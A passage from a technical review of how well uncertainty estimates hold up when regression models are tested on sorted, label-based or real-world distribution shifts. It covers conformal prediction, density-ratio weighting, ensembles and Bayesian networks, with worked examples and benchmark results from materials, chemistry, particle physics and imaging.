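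For an interpolation test, the inner gap should be about as wide as the outer one and should not touch it, since two adjacent gaps form a single gap of twice the width. Label-based splits can be nested in the same way, but then the tuning also adapts to the noise selected by the cutoff. The chosen setting may widen σ to cover labels that passed the cutoff by chance as well as unfamiliar inputs.

With ten outer chunks, two inner splits and five candidate settings, nesting increases the training runs for each method from ten to 110. This is practical for small tables, but the choice of setting is least certain there because each inner stretch may hold only a few dozen rows.

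## Can recalibration after training repair the estimates?

Recalibration adjusts a trained model's uncertainty bands using its errors on held-out data. This can make the bands wide enough on average for inputs like the held-out ones, but it can't guarantee the same for a withheld chunk, because none of the held-out errors come from there. Any finite band in that chunk depends on an assumption about how errors grow away from the data.

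### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a form of recalibration that comes with a proof. Its simplest version, split conformal prediction, works with any regression model. For 90% bands, the steps are:

1. Set aside n labelled rows as a calibration set and train the model on the rest.
2. Predict the label of each calibration row and record the absolute error, |y − μ|.
3. Sort the errors and find the one at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. Call it q.
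4. For every new input, give the band μ ± q.

Suppose a calibration set of 19 concrete mixtures has these errors, in MPa: 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 1.2, 1.6, 1.9, 2.3, 2.7, 3.0, 3.4, 3.8, 4.1, 4.6, 5.0, 5.5, 6.0, 6.4, 7.0 and 9.1. Since 0.9 × 20 = 18, q is the 18th smallest error, 7.0 MPa.

If the calibration rows and the new row are exchangeable, the band for the new row contains the true value with a probability of at least 90%, however poor the model is and however the data are distributed. Exchangeable means that every order in which the rows could have arrived is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all 20 errors are ranked. It is no larger than 7.0 if it takes one of the lowest 18 places, which has a probability of 18/20. With fewer than nine calibration rows, the required position is past the end of the list, so the band must be infinitely wide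 to guarantee 90%.

Random splits produce exchangeable rows, but sorted splits don't, because the tester picks the withheld rows by their position in the sorted order. Suppose a tester withholds the top chunk of a PCA split and the 19 mixtures come from the other nine chunks. If the model's errors on ten mixtures from the top chunk are 2, 4, 5, 8, 9, 11, 13, 14, 17 and 21 MPa, only three are below 7.0 MPa, so coverage falls from 90% to 30%.

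A common refinement divides each error by the model's σ before sorting, so the band becomes μ ± qσ. If σ is 3.5 MPa for all the familiar mixtures, q is 2.0. If σ rises to 5.25 MPa in the withheld chunk, the band is ±10.5 MPa and covers five of the ten mixtures. To cover nine, σ would have to rise to 8.5 MPa. This recalibration multiplies every σ by the same number, so it cannot correct a σ that rises too little in the withheld chunk.

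The guarantee is also an average over all inputs and labels. *Calibrated Conformal Prediction Intervals for Microphysical Process Rates* (2026) warns that coverage can be lower in some ranges of the target variable, and an outer chunk of a label-based split is such a range. In the earlier example where noise makes up half of the label variance, an exact model's 90% bands would cover only about 71% of the labels in the top tenth.

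### Weighting the held-out errors

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, extended the method to cases where the inputs change but their relation to the label doesn't. They give each calibration error a weight equal to the ratio of test density to training density at its input:

w(x) = p_test(x) / p_train(x).

For a new input x, calibration row i gets the share w(xᵢ) / (Σ w(xⱼ) + w(x)), where the sum runs over the calibration rows. The remaining share, w(x) / (Σ w(xⱼ) + w(x)), goes to an error of infinity, because the new row's own error is unknown and might be the largest. The cutoff q is the smallest error for which the shares of all errors up to and including q add up to at least 90%. With equal weights, this is ordinary split conformal prediction.

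Suppose 90% of the calibration mixtures are dry, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 3 MPa. The other 10% are wet, with a standard deviation of 9 MPa. In a large calibration set, the unweighted cutoff for 90% coverage is about 5.8 MPa. If half of the mixtures in use are wet, this cutoff covers only 71% of all mixtures. Weighting dry mixtures by 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and wet ones by 0.5/0.1 = 5 raises the cutoff to 11.5 MPa and restores 90% coverage overall, but coverage is nearly 100% for dry mixtures and 80% for wet ones.

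This shift is partial because wet mixtures are rare in the calibration set but not absent. Tibshirani and colleagues tested such a shift on 1,503 noise measurements of aircraft wing sections. They resampled the test rows to make some values of two features more common. Over 5,000 trials, ordinary 90% bands covered 90.2% of the original test rows and 82.2% of the resampled ones. Weighting raised coverage of the resampled rows to 90.8% with the true density ratio and 91.0% with an estimated one. *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) also found in simulations that weighting restored average coverage when the standard deviation of the test inputs was 20% larger or smaller than that of the training inputs.

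Weighting makes calibration depend mostly on fewer rows, so coverage varies more from one calibration set to another. A common formula for the effective number of calibration rows is (Σw)² / Σw², where w is the weight of each row. With 90 dry and 10 wet mixtures, the 100 rows count as only 36. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) measured this effect on simulated data. Unweighted bands fell further below their target coverage as the shift grew. Weighted bands largely avoided this, but their coverage varied much more between trials. Capping the largest weights reduced that variation.

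### Why weights fail on a withheld chunk

In a PCA split, the training density is zero throughout the withheld chunk, so the ratio of test to training density is undefined there. The proof by Tibshirani and colleagues does not cover this case because it requires the training density to be positive wherever the test density is.

The calibration rows all lie outside the withheld chunk, where the test density is zero, so the formula gives them zero weight. The new row then has the entire share, and the shares reach 90% only at an infinite error, which makes the band infinite. Even with some overlap, the band is infinite whenever the new row's share exceeds 10%.

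Without further assumptions, only an infinite band is justified. For any finite band, some function fits all the training data equally well but leaves the band inside the withheld chunk. The function with hidden waves in Thakur and colleagues' artificial example shows how this can happen.

Label-based splits have the same problem. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook, also applies weighting to label shift, in which the distribution of labels changes but the distribution of inputs for each label doesn't. The natural weight is a ratio of label densities, which is undefined for the withheld labels because their training density is zero.

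Software can hide the failure because it uses an estimate of the ratio. A common approach is to train a classifier to distinguish test inputs from calibration inputs and set the weight w = p/(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability that an input is from the test set. In the wing-section experiment, one classifier sometimes returned a p of exactly 1, which makes the weight infinite, so Tibshirani and colleagues limited p to between 0.01 and 0.99.

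On a PCA split, a good classifier could separate the two sets perfectly. With the same limits, every calibration row would then have a weight of 1/99 and every test row a weight of 99. The band would be infinite with fewer than about 88,000 calibration rows. With far more, it would be finite but close to the unweighted band, because all the calibration errors would have equal weight. Some versions leave out the test row's weight, so they always return a finite band and give no warning.

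### Coverage on data cut into separate ranges

Researchers often test conformal methods on shifts they design themselves. For example, *Finite-Sample Optimal Conformal Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* (2026) shifts each of four UCI datasets along one variable, such as age for the concrete dataset. Few studies have measured coverage on PCA or label-based splits, but two have used similar ones.

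Joshi, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Likelihood-Ratio Regularized Quantile Regression*, predicted violent crime rates in 1,994 US communities. They trained a linear model on a random half of the data and split the other half at the median share of residents from one racial group. They calibrated on communities at or below the median and tested on those above it, repeating this for four groups. Unweighted prediction bands covered too few test communities for two groups and too many for the other two, so splitting data by a feature's value can also make bands too wide.

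Methods that estimated the density ratio did not reliably reach the target either. The ranges don't overlap on the chosen feature, so there was no true ratio to estimate. Joshi and colleagues' method, which avoids estimating the ratio directly, came closer to the target, but its proof also assumes that the ratio exists and so doesn't guarantee this result. The test is also milder than a PCA split, because the model itself had trained on communities from both sides of the cut.

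In *KMM-CP*, Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun (2026) withheld the 15% of molecules in each dataset whose chemical structure was farthest from the dataset's average. This tests extrapolation in all directions at once. The task was classification, so the method returns a set of possible classes instead of a band. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between target and actual coverage for targets from 50% to 90%. The three columns for withheld molecules refer to calibration within one class, such as non-toxic molecules.

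| Property predicted | Random split | Withheld, unweighted | Withheld, weighted | Withheld, weighted, half dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes mutations | 1.2 | 8.4 | 7.9 | 7.2 |
| Enters the brain | 3.5 | 45.8 | 35.3 | 27.0 |
| Blocks HIV | 0.4 | 18.3 | 9.8 | 2.2 |
| General toxicity | 2.5 | 43.7 | 5.7 | 2.0 |
| Heart toxicity | 2.5 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 1.9 |

The unweighted method generally covered too little. On the toxicity data, its coverage averaged about 26%, 43.7 points below the average target of 70%.

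Weighting helped a great deal on that dataset. This can be consistent with the argument about separate ranges, because Laghuvarapu and colleagues calculated the weights from 64 numbers in the network's last hidden layer, where the two groups of molecules may overlap even though their structures don't. The method works if molecules with similar values in that layer also have similar errors, but this assumption seems to have failed for the molecules that enter the brain.

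The last column comes from a version that makes no prediction for the half of the test molecules least like the calibration set. Declining to predict on unfamiliar inputs is sensible, but the researchers fixed the share at 50% in advance. Every point in the withheld chunk of a PCA split lies outside the training range along the component, and this version would still make predictions for half of them.

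### Replacing the guarantee with an assumption

Instead of weighting errors, a method can assume that errors grow in proportion to some measure of unfamiliarity. Azizi, Bodik and colleagues (2025), in *CLEAR*, use the disagreement within an ensemble for this. Their band is

μ ± (γ₁ × aleatoric width + γ₂ × epistemic width).

This method uses two multipliers, γ₁ and γ₂, where ordinary recalibration uses one. The tester tries many values of the ratio λ = γ₂/γ₁, and for each one sets γ₁ so that the bands cover the target share of calibration rows. The tester then keeps the λ with the best score on validation data. Bands score better when they are narrow but still contain the labels.

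Azizi and colleagues used random splits for the 17 real datasets, so only their simulations are relevant to extrapolation. They drew 5,000 points with normally distributed inputs and measured coverage at increasing distances from the centre, with a target of 90%. Bands based only on aleatoric uncertainty covered too little where data were sparse. Bands based only on epistemic uncertainty covered slightly too little near the centre and became too wide far from it. Coverage of the combined bands stayed close to the target at every distance.

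A sorted split would be harder for this method. About 68 of the simulation's 1,500 validation points would lie more than two standard deviations from the centre. These sparse points help to determine λ, but withholding an outer chunk removes those on that side.

In the earlier concrete example, the five networks have a noise level of 4 MPa for both mixtures, but the standard deviation of their means is about 0.6 MPa for the familiar mixture and 10.8 MPa for the unfamiliar one. Suppose familiar mixtures need a band of ±6.7 MPa. Adjusting γ₁ can produce exactly that band with either λ = 1 or λ = 3, but the band for the unfamiliar mixture is then ±21 MPa with λ = 1 and ±41 MPa with λ = 3. If the networks disagree by about the same amount on every familiar mixture, the validation data can't show which λ is right.

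Feng and colleagues tested a different assumption on real sorted splits. As well as running the search described earlier, they trained their three Gaussian processes once on the initial region and multiplied σ by a factor between one and four. The factor depends on three measures of how far an input lies from the training data:

- the average distance to its nearest training points;
- the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance from the centre of the data and takes account of correlations between features;
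- the distance to the convex hull of the training data, measured along principal components.

They compare each distance with its 95th percentile on held-out rows from the initial region. They then rescale every σ by a single multiplier calculated from the errors on those rows. Neither training nor recalibration uses the withheld labels. The upper limit of four is a choice, and the familiar data can't show whether it is high enough.

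The table gives the results on the withheld rows. Growth in σ is relative to held-out familiar rows. R² is the share of the variance in the labels that the predictions explain, and it is negative when they do worse than always predicting the average of the withheld labels.

| Split | Training rows | Withheld rows | Growth in σ before widening | Growth after widening | Coverage of 90% bands | R² |
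|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formate oxidation, above 70th percentile | 214 | 92 | 1.13 | 1.17 | 97.8% | 0.52 |
| Formate oxidation, above 80th percentile | 245 | 61 | 1.14 | 1.23 | 96.7% | 0.54 |
| Oxygen catalysts, cobalt levels 4 to 7 | 406 | 56 | 1.73 | 2.90 | 100% | −7.74 |

On the main formate split, the bands contained 90 of the 92 withheld values, compared with about 83 expected from a calibrated model. The bands were therefore somewhat too wide, which is safer than too narrow. Moving the cutoff to the 80th percentile gave almost the same result. However, the distance-based factor can explain little of this coverage, because it raised the growth in σ only from 1.13 to 1.17. Feng and colleagues report coverage only for the widened model, so the original Gaussian processes might have done equally well with the single multiplier.

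The cobalt split shows that coverage means little by itself. With an R² of −7.74, the typical error was almost three times the standard deviation of the withheld values. To cover every value, at least some bands had to extend about that far on either side of the prediction. If the withheld values are roughly normal, a band extending 1.6 standard deviations on either side of their average would have covered 90% of them. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the predictions were poor and the uncertainty conservative, and they advise interpreting increases in σ alongside error and coverage.

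They also ran a PCA split with five chunks on the formate data, withholding each fifth along the first principal component in turn. The 90% bands covered 92.1% of the withheld values on average. Compared with familiar data, σ was 3.23 times as large in the first fifth, 1.26 times as large in the last, and 0.78 times as large in the fourth. The average coverage is encouraging, but it can hide a failure in a single chunk. For example, four chunks with 100% coverage and one with 60% would average 92%.

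## How well do these splits stand in for shifts met in practice?

A method that is overconfident on sorted splits is usually overconfident on shifts met in practice too, but good results on sorted splits are a less reliable guide to performance in practice. A sorted split shifts the data along one direction, and only within the dataset's range. A new laboratory, camera or raw material can shift the data along directions in which the training data hardly vary, or far beyond the dataset's range.

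### What one direction leaves untested

The first principal component is the direction in which a dataset varies most, but it may account for little of the total variation, as is probably the case for the kin8nm robot-arm data. The rows that a PCA split withholds are then ordinary in most other directions.

A bigger gap is that PCA splits don't test shifts along directions in which the data have almost no variance. Suppose each row of a table lists the shares of the ingredients in a concrete mixture, and the shares always add up to 100%. If an engineer adds steel fibres, for which the table has no column, the listed shares might add up to only 97%. No row in the table has that total, so a PCA split cannot withhold such a row for testing.

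Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, show that such a shift can ruin the predictions of a Bayesian neural network. The argument is easiest to follow for one linear layer:

1. The layer computes w·x, where x is the input measured from the training average. Each weight in w has an independent normal prior with mean 0 and variance α².
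2. Let c be a direction of length 1 along which the training inputs do not vary, so c·x = 0 for every training row.
3. Let w_c = w·c be the part of the weights along c. It contributes w_c × (c·x) to the output, which is zero for every training row.
4. The training data therefore contain no information about w_c, and its posterior is the same as its prior.
5. A new input that moves a distance d along c changes the output by w_c × d, which is random with a standard deviation of αd.

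Nearly constant directions behave in almost the same way. In a linear regression with n training rows and noise standard deviation s, the posterior variance of the weight along a principal component is 1/(1/α² + nv/s²), where α is the prior standard deviation of the weight and v is the variance of the inputs along that component. The table uses n = 1,000, α = 1 and s = 0.5, with standardised labels.

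| Direction | Variance of training inputs | Epistemic σ from a shift of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First component of the ten-mixture example | 1.8 | 0.012 |
| Second component of that example | 0.2 | 0.035 |
| A nearly constant direction | 0.000001 | 0.998 |

A shift of the same length adds about 85 times as much uncertainty in the last row as in the first, and that uncertainty is as large as the whole spread of the labels.

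In a linear model, the shift increases only σ. The average prediction does not change, because the random weight is as likely to be positive as negative. In a network with ReLU neurons, the average prediction changes too. If a neuron's input is 0 before the shift, that input is normally distributed afterwards with a standard deviation of αd. The neuron replaces negative values with zero, so its average output is about 0.40αd, and later layers receive a signal unrelated to the data. In an ordinary network trained with a penalty on large weights, w_c becomes zero, so the shift does not affect the predictions.

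Izmailov and colleagues checked this on images of handwritten digits. They sampled the weights of a Bayesian network by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a very computationally intensive method that comes close to the exact posterior. The Bayesian network and an ordinary one were about equally robust to noise added along the 50 principal components with the highest variance. When the noise was along the 50 components with the lowest variance, the ordinary network was very robust but the Bayesian one was not. They also report that a larger Bayesian network classified 44% of heavily pixelated photographs correctly, against 69% for an ordinary network, although the Bayesian network was more than five percentage points more accurate on undamaged photographs.

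These experiments measured classification accuracy. For a regression model, a larger σ on the fibre mixture could be appropriate, depending on whether fibres affect strength. The harm is clearest when a shift that is irrelevant to the label, such as a recording error, still changes the prediction.

According to Izmailov and colleagues, deep ensembles, MC dropout and SWAG largely avoid the problem because they stay close to ordinary training. But for the same reason, they can fail in the opposite way. If training leaves every member of an ensemble insensitive to a direction, their predictions will still agree however far an input moves along it. If the fibres do change the strength, σ will then be too small.

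Two proposed remedies treat directions in which the data barely vary in opposite ways. Izmailov and colleagues use a prior whose variance along each principal component grows with the variance of the data, so weights along nearly constant directions stay close to zero. This improved accuracy on most of their damaged images. MaxWEnt-SVD, described earlier, varies the weights most along those directions, which makes σ largest there. The prior protects predictions against irrelevant changes, while MaxWEnt-SVD flags unfamiliar inputs. A split along the first component can't show which is better for a given use.

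A tester can cover part of this gap with little extra work by sorting the data along the last few principal components as well as the first. No split will help with a direction that has no variance, but the tester can add realistic recording errors to the inputs of ordinary test rows. The measured concrete strengths remain valid for these rows because an error in recording the recipe does not change the concrete itself.

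### Is a withheld group really new?

Researchers often withhold a category that sounds unfamiliar, such as all materials containing a certain element, instead of sorting the data. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one that ran the concrete study, examined more than 700 such tests in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*. They used three databases of computed properties with between 76,000 and about a million entries. Each test withheld one element, one row or column of the periodic table, or one type of crystal symmetry. The main task was to predict formation energy, the energy change when a compound forms from its elements.

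Most of these tests were easy. On one database, a graph neural network explained more than 95% of the variance in 85% of the tests that left out one element. Boosted decision trees, a much simpler model, did so in 68%.

To find out why, Li and colleagues took the features that a model uses to describe each material, compressed them to two dimensions, and estimated the density of the training data around each test material. They counted a test material as covered if this density was above a fixed threshold.

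| Withheld group | Share of test materials that the training data cover |
|---|---|
| Any element in the fifth row of the periodic table | 93% |
| Five or more elements in one material | 92% |
| Magnesium | 76% |
| Oxygen | 13% |
| Hydrogen | 13% |

Predictions were more accurate for covered materials. In the oxygen test, the model explained over 90% of the variance for the few covered materials and almost none for the rest. The boundary between the two groups is rough, because it depends on a chosen threshold and because compressing the data to two dimensions can make outlying points look surrounded, as in the convex-hull pictures discussed earlier. Li and colleagues also note that density does not correlate perfectly with individual errors. But these limitations are far too small to explain the contrast between magnesium and oxygen.

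The study did not test uncertainty estimates, but two of its findings matter for them. First, every model overestimated the formation energies of hydrogen and fluorine compounds. Disagreement within an ensemble would not reveal such a shared error. Second, more training data sometimes increased the error. In the largest database, the average error on withheld hydrogen compounds grew fivefold as the training set grew from 10,000 to a million materials, while the error on familiar materials kept falling. More training data usually makes ensemble members agree more closely, so σ could shrink while the errors grow.

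The same check applies to sorted splits. Withheld rows may differ from the training rows along the sorting direction and still lie close to them in the features the model relies on, in which case a small σ is correct. Along with the scores, testers could report the share of withheld rows that fall in well-covered regions, or they could score the covered and uncovered rows separately.

Clustering is another way to choose a group. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses k-means to divide the Boston, concrete and wine datasets into two clusters based only on the inputs, and trains mostly on the more spread-out cluster. With two clusters, the split may resemble a PCA split with a single cut near the middle, because k-means separates the clusters with a flat boundary halfway between their centres, and the line joining the centres often runs close to the first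 principal component.

### Extreme molecules

Chemists often look for molecules with extreme properties, so they have adopted label-based splits on a large scale. *BOOM* (2025), a benchmark covering ten molecular properties, estimates how common each property value is and withholds the molecules with the rarest values. For QM9, a standard collection of about 130,000 small molecules, it withholds the rarest 10%.

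If the distribution of values has a single peak, the rarest values lie at the two ends, and the test measures extrapolation. If it has two peaks, some of the rarest values may lie between the peaks. The test then mixes extrapolation with interpolation, and one score for all the withheld molecules can hide a failure in either.

*Multi-Task Fine-Tuning Enables Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Atomistic Models* (2026) reuses these splits for eight QM9 properties. *Known Unknowns* (Segal, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2025) tests extrapolation to property values above the training range in molecules and solid materials. All three works are about accuracy. They show that there is demand for the split, but give no evidence on whether σ grows enough.

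*Improving the accuracy and generalizability of molecular property regression models* (2025) also concerns accuracy, but one of its tests would suit uncertainty estimates well. Besides withholding the top and bottom 10% of three measured properties, it tests predictions of molecular weight, training on molecules up to 600 daltons and testing on 300 heavier ones. The model receives only the number of atoms of each of 12 elements. Molecular weight is a weighted sum of those counts, so the labels contain no noise and no molecule can exceed the cutoff by chance. This removes the selection problem that complicates other label-based splits, so if σ were too small on the heavier molecules, the model would be the cause.

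### Shifts that go further than the data

A sorted split can reach only as far as the most distant rows in the dataset. An outer tenth typically reaches half a standard deviation, but a simulation or a new experiment can easily go several times as far.

Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, examined how σ behaves over longer distances. An interatomic potential predicts the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the forces between them. They trained theirs on 90% of 4,788 arrangements of carbon atoms, as diamond, graphite and graphene. They built four kinds of ensemble with 100 members each. Depending on the kind, the members differed in their resampled training data, dropped-out neurons, random starting weights, or the point in training at which they were saved.

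On the randomly withheld 10%, σ and the errors were mostly of similar size, although the ensemble trained on resampled data was often overconfident. The researchers then stretched and compressed each crystal by up to 10% and compared the predicted energies with quantum-mechanical calculations. For diamond, most of the reference values were more than one σ from the predictions. The predicted energy flattened out as the crystal stretched, while the true energy rose.

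σ did grow at first as the crystals left the training range, but more slowly than the errors. Further out it levelled off or even fell while the errors kept rising. This happened with every ensemble and every form of carbon, although for graphite and graphene it took distortions of up to 20%. A graph neural network trained on the same data showed similar overconfidence, and in some cases its σ levelled off too.

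Kurniawan and colleagues suspected that their tanh neurons were the cause, because the outputs of such neurons stop changing far from the data. Many neurons had reached their output limits under extreme compression, but so had many near the crystal's normal size, where the model worked well, so the cause remains unknown. Dropping out a larger share of neurons widened the bands for stretched diamond but made little difference for compressed diamond. At 80%, the network could no longer learn the shape of the energy curve.

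The researchers used principal components for diagnosis, not to split the data. The first two components accounted for 98% of the variance in the description of each atom's surroundings. On a plot of these two, the compressed graphite and graphene lay outside the training data, and the distorted diamond barely overlapped with it. This explains why predictions got worse for these structures, but not why σ was small. The plot also can't show departures from the training data along the other components.

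The evidence comes from a single chemical element, but it suggests that any test on an outer chunk can miss a problem farther out, where σ may fall after rising across the chunk. A tester can check for this without new labels by moving inputs further along the component, well past the last real row, and plotting σ. A fall would be a warning even though the true values there are unknown.

A particle-physics example shows how much depends on how the true relation behaves beyond the training data. In *Generative models uncertainty estimation* (2022), Anderlini, Chimpoesh and colleagues studied a neural network that imitates a particle detector at CERN's LHCb experiment. They split the data with straight lines through the space of particle momentum and angle, trained on about 948,000 examples on one side, and divided the 524,000 on the other side into bands at increasing distances.

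They compared the real and simulated shares of pions, a common particle, that the detector would mistake for other particles. σ grew with distance. For pions mistaken for muons, the trend in the training region continued, and the uncertainty bounds contained the real share in most bands. For pions mistaken for kaons, the real share first fell and then rose again, and the bounds were too narrow in the last bands. Both results come from the same split and networks, so a tester who looked only at the muon result would have trusted σ too much.

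### Object detectors in unfamiliar traffic

Sicking and colleagues also tested W-dropout on shifts between separate image collections, rather than shifts created by sorting data. They trained an object detector on each of six collections of traffic images to draw boxes around vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. One collection is computer-generated and another was taken entirely at night. They then compared W-dropout with MC dropout by testing each detector on the other five collections.

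W-dropout generally had a much lower ECE on images from its training collection and on the other collections. Neither method performed well when the shift was between the night images and the rest, which were mostly taken in daylight.

In a second experiment, they blurred the test images or added random noise to each pixel. The table gives the ECE.

| Images | Blur, MC dropout | Blur, W-dropout | Noise, MC dropout | Noise, W-dropout |
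|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 1.03 | 1.08 | 1.02 | 1.08 |
| SynScapes (computer-generated) | 1.08 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| A2D2 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 1.14 | 0.62 |
| Nightowls (night) | 1.07 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| NuImages | 0.91 | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| BDD100k | 1.01 | 0.39 | 0.83 | 0.63 |

W-dropout did better in nine of the 12 comparisons. The exceptions were both KITTI results and the noisy NuImages result. On undamaged KITTI images, its ECE was 0.43 against 0.83 for MC dropout, so even mild blur eliminated a large advantage. This may be partly because KITTI is the smallest collection, with 3,622 training images against 69,281 for the largest.

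Three features of the experiment limit what it shows about unfamiliar inputs. W-dropout was already ahead on familiar images, where it learns how noisy the box positions are, so its lead on unfamiliar images may have little to do with detecting the shift. The comparison also leaves out parametric ensembles, its main competitor on tabular data. The scores exclude predicted boxes that hardly overlap a real object, so a detector's σ is not penalized for objects it missed entirely because of blur or darkness.

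### Medical, microscope and satellite images

Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023) make the most direct comparison in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, because they ran the same methods on constructed label splits and on real-world images.

The constructed splits use two sets of artificial images, one for counting between 1 and 200 cells and the other for estimating the angle of a chair between 0 and 90 degrees. For each task, the training data cover only the middle of the range in the "tails" version (51 to 150 cells, for example) and only the ends in the "gap" version. The image determines the label almost completely in both tasks, so the labels contain little random noise.

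The six real-world sets are as follows:

- wealth estimated from satellite images, tested on African countries absent from training;
- the volume of a heart chamber on ultrasound, trained on contracted hearts and tested on relaxed, fuller ones;
- the size of brain tumours on scans, with the scans split at random;
- the size of skin lesions, trained on Austrian images and tested on Australian ones;
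- the area of cell nuclei in tissue samples from different hospitals;
- the area of buildings in aerial images, trained on two American cities and tested on a rural part of Austria.

For every method, they adjusted the bands to cover exactly 90% of familiar validation images, then measured coverage on the test images. The table shows their results averaged over the sets of each kind. Quantile regression trains a network to output the two ends of the band directly.

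| Method | No shift | Tails withheld | Gap withheld | Six real-world sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal prediction, constant width | 91% | 58% | 65% | 76% |
| Ordinary ensemble | 90% | 56% | 71% | 80% |
| Parametric network | 90% | 58% | 68% | 76% |
| Parametric ensemble | 91% | 60% | 72% | 79% |
| Quantile regression | 91% | 59% | 67% | 76% |
| Parametric network that can decline | 90% | 90% | 90% | 78% |

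None of the first five methods reached 90% on any real-world set. Coverage was lowest, at 55%, for the parametric ensemble on tissue samples.

The constructed splits look milder in this table than they are, because their test sets also include the training range. If the test images are spread evenly over the full range and coverage is 90% within the training range, the first five methods cover on average only about 18% of the withheld tails for cells and 8% for chairs. The figures for the withheld gaps are about 43% and 32%, so σ was much less reliable when the ends were withheld than when the middle was.

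The results for the last method in the table are the clearest reason for caution about constructed splits. The method models how densely the training images fill the feature space of the network's last hidden layer, and makes no prediction for a test image in a sparse area. Its threshold is set to reject the 5% of validation images in the sparsest areas. On the constructed splits, the method stayed calibrated by rejecting nearly all the unfamiliar images. When the tails were withheld from training, it made predictions for 54% of the cell test images, and about half of the test images were in the training range.

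On the real-world sets, this raised the average coverage of the parametric network by only two percentage points, compared with 27 points on the constructed splits. For heart volumes, it rejected 29% of the images, but coverage on the rest rose only from 73% to 75%. Many of the images it rejected were no worse than those it kept.

Gustafsson and colleagues do not know why the method fails on real images, and suggest that they may need a better density model. Another possible reason is that each artificial set changes only the property the network has learned to measure, so the network's features change with the label. A different tissue stain or camera can alter an image in ways that barely affect those features.

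Intuition was a poor guide to the size of a shift here too. Gustafsson and colleagues thought images of Vienna or of a county in Washington State might be closer to the American cities than the rural Austrian images were, but coverage did not clearly improve when they made the swap. The rise in prediction error from familiar to test images was a better guide, since coverage was generally worse where errors had risen more. The tissue samples were the main exception.

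More recent results on tabular data follow the same pattern. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) compares methods on seven engineering datasets under no shift, a soft shift and a hard shift. Without a shift, four conformal methods stayed close to their target coverage on every dataset, never falling below 94.6%. Coverage dropped under the soft shift and collapsed under the hard one, where no method that makes a prediction for every input maintained its target coverage. The differences between methods without a shift were small compared with these drops.

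### Do rankings carry over?

Someone choosing a method needs to know whether the best one on a sorted split will also be best in use. The results of Gustafsson and colleagues allow a rough check for the five methods that always make a prediction. Their order by average coverage on the real-world image sets is ordinary ensemble, parametric ensemble, quantile regression, conformal prediction, parametric network. The rank correlation (1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones) between this order and the order on the gap splits is 0.6. For the tails splits, where the ordinary ensemble came last, it is 0.

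The tissue samples, one of the real-world sets, have a large influence on this. On them, conformal prediction covered 84% and the parametric ensemble 55%, the reverse of their usual order. Without that set, the ranking of the methods on the other five matches their ranking on the gap splits exactly, while the correlation with the tails splits is still only 0.1. This does not establish that interpolation tests are the better predictor, because there are only two gap splits and five methods, and the match is perfect only after the tissue samples are removed. The five methods' averages on the real images also lie within about four percentage points of each other.

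The results differ more for the method that can decline to predict. It did far better than the others on the constructed splits, but on the real images an ordinary ensemble had slightly better coverage and made a prediction for every input.

W-dropout had better ECE than MC dropout on the sorted splits of the tabular data, and also on most of the traffic images. But Sicking and colleagues found the same advantage on random test sets, so the sorted splits weren't needed to predict it. On the tabular data under shift, the two methods nearly tied on NLL and Wasserstein score, and the published scores for blurred and noisy images cover only ECE.

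The materials study suggests that model rankings, at least for accuracy, may carry over between two shifts when both stay within regions the training data covers well, and may change when one of them leaves those regions. When Li and colleagues withheld crystal symmetries, which the training data mostly covered anyway, the models ranked much as they did on random splits. When they withheld hydrogen, fluorine or oxygen, the random forest came first or second, although it had the largest average error of the five models on a random split of the same database.

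A stronger answer would need datasets with naturally occurring shifts. Researchers could rank nine methods on sorted splits of one concrete producer's strength measurements, then rank them again on measurements from a second producer that uses different cement. One such pair would prove little, since the ranking can change with a single dataset, as it did with the tissue samples. With a dozen or more pairs, researchers could measure how often the top-ranked method on sorted splits also ranks first on the second producer's data, and whether PCA or label-based splits better predict which method that will be.
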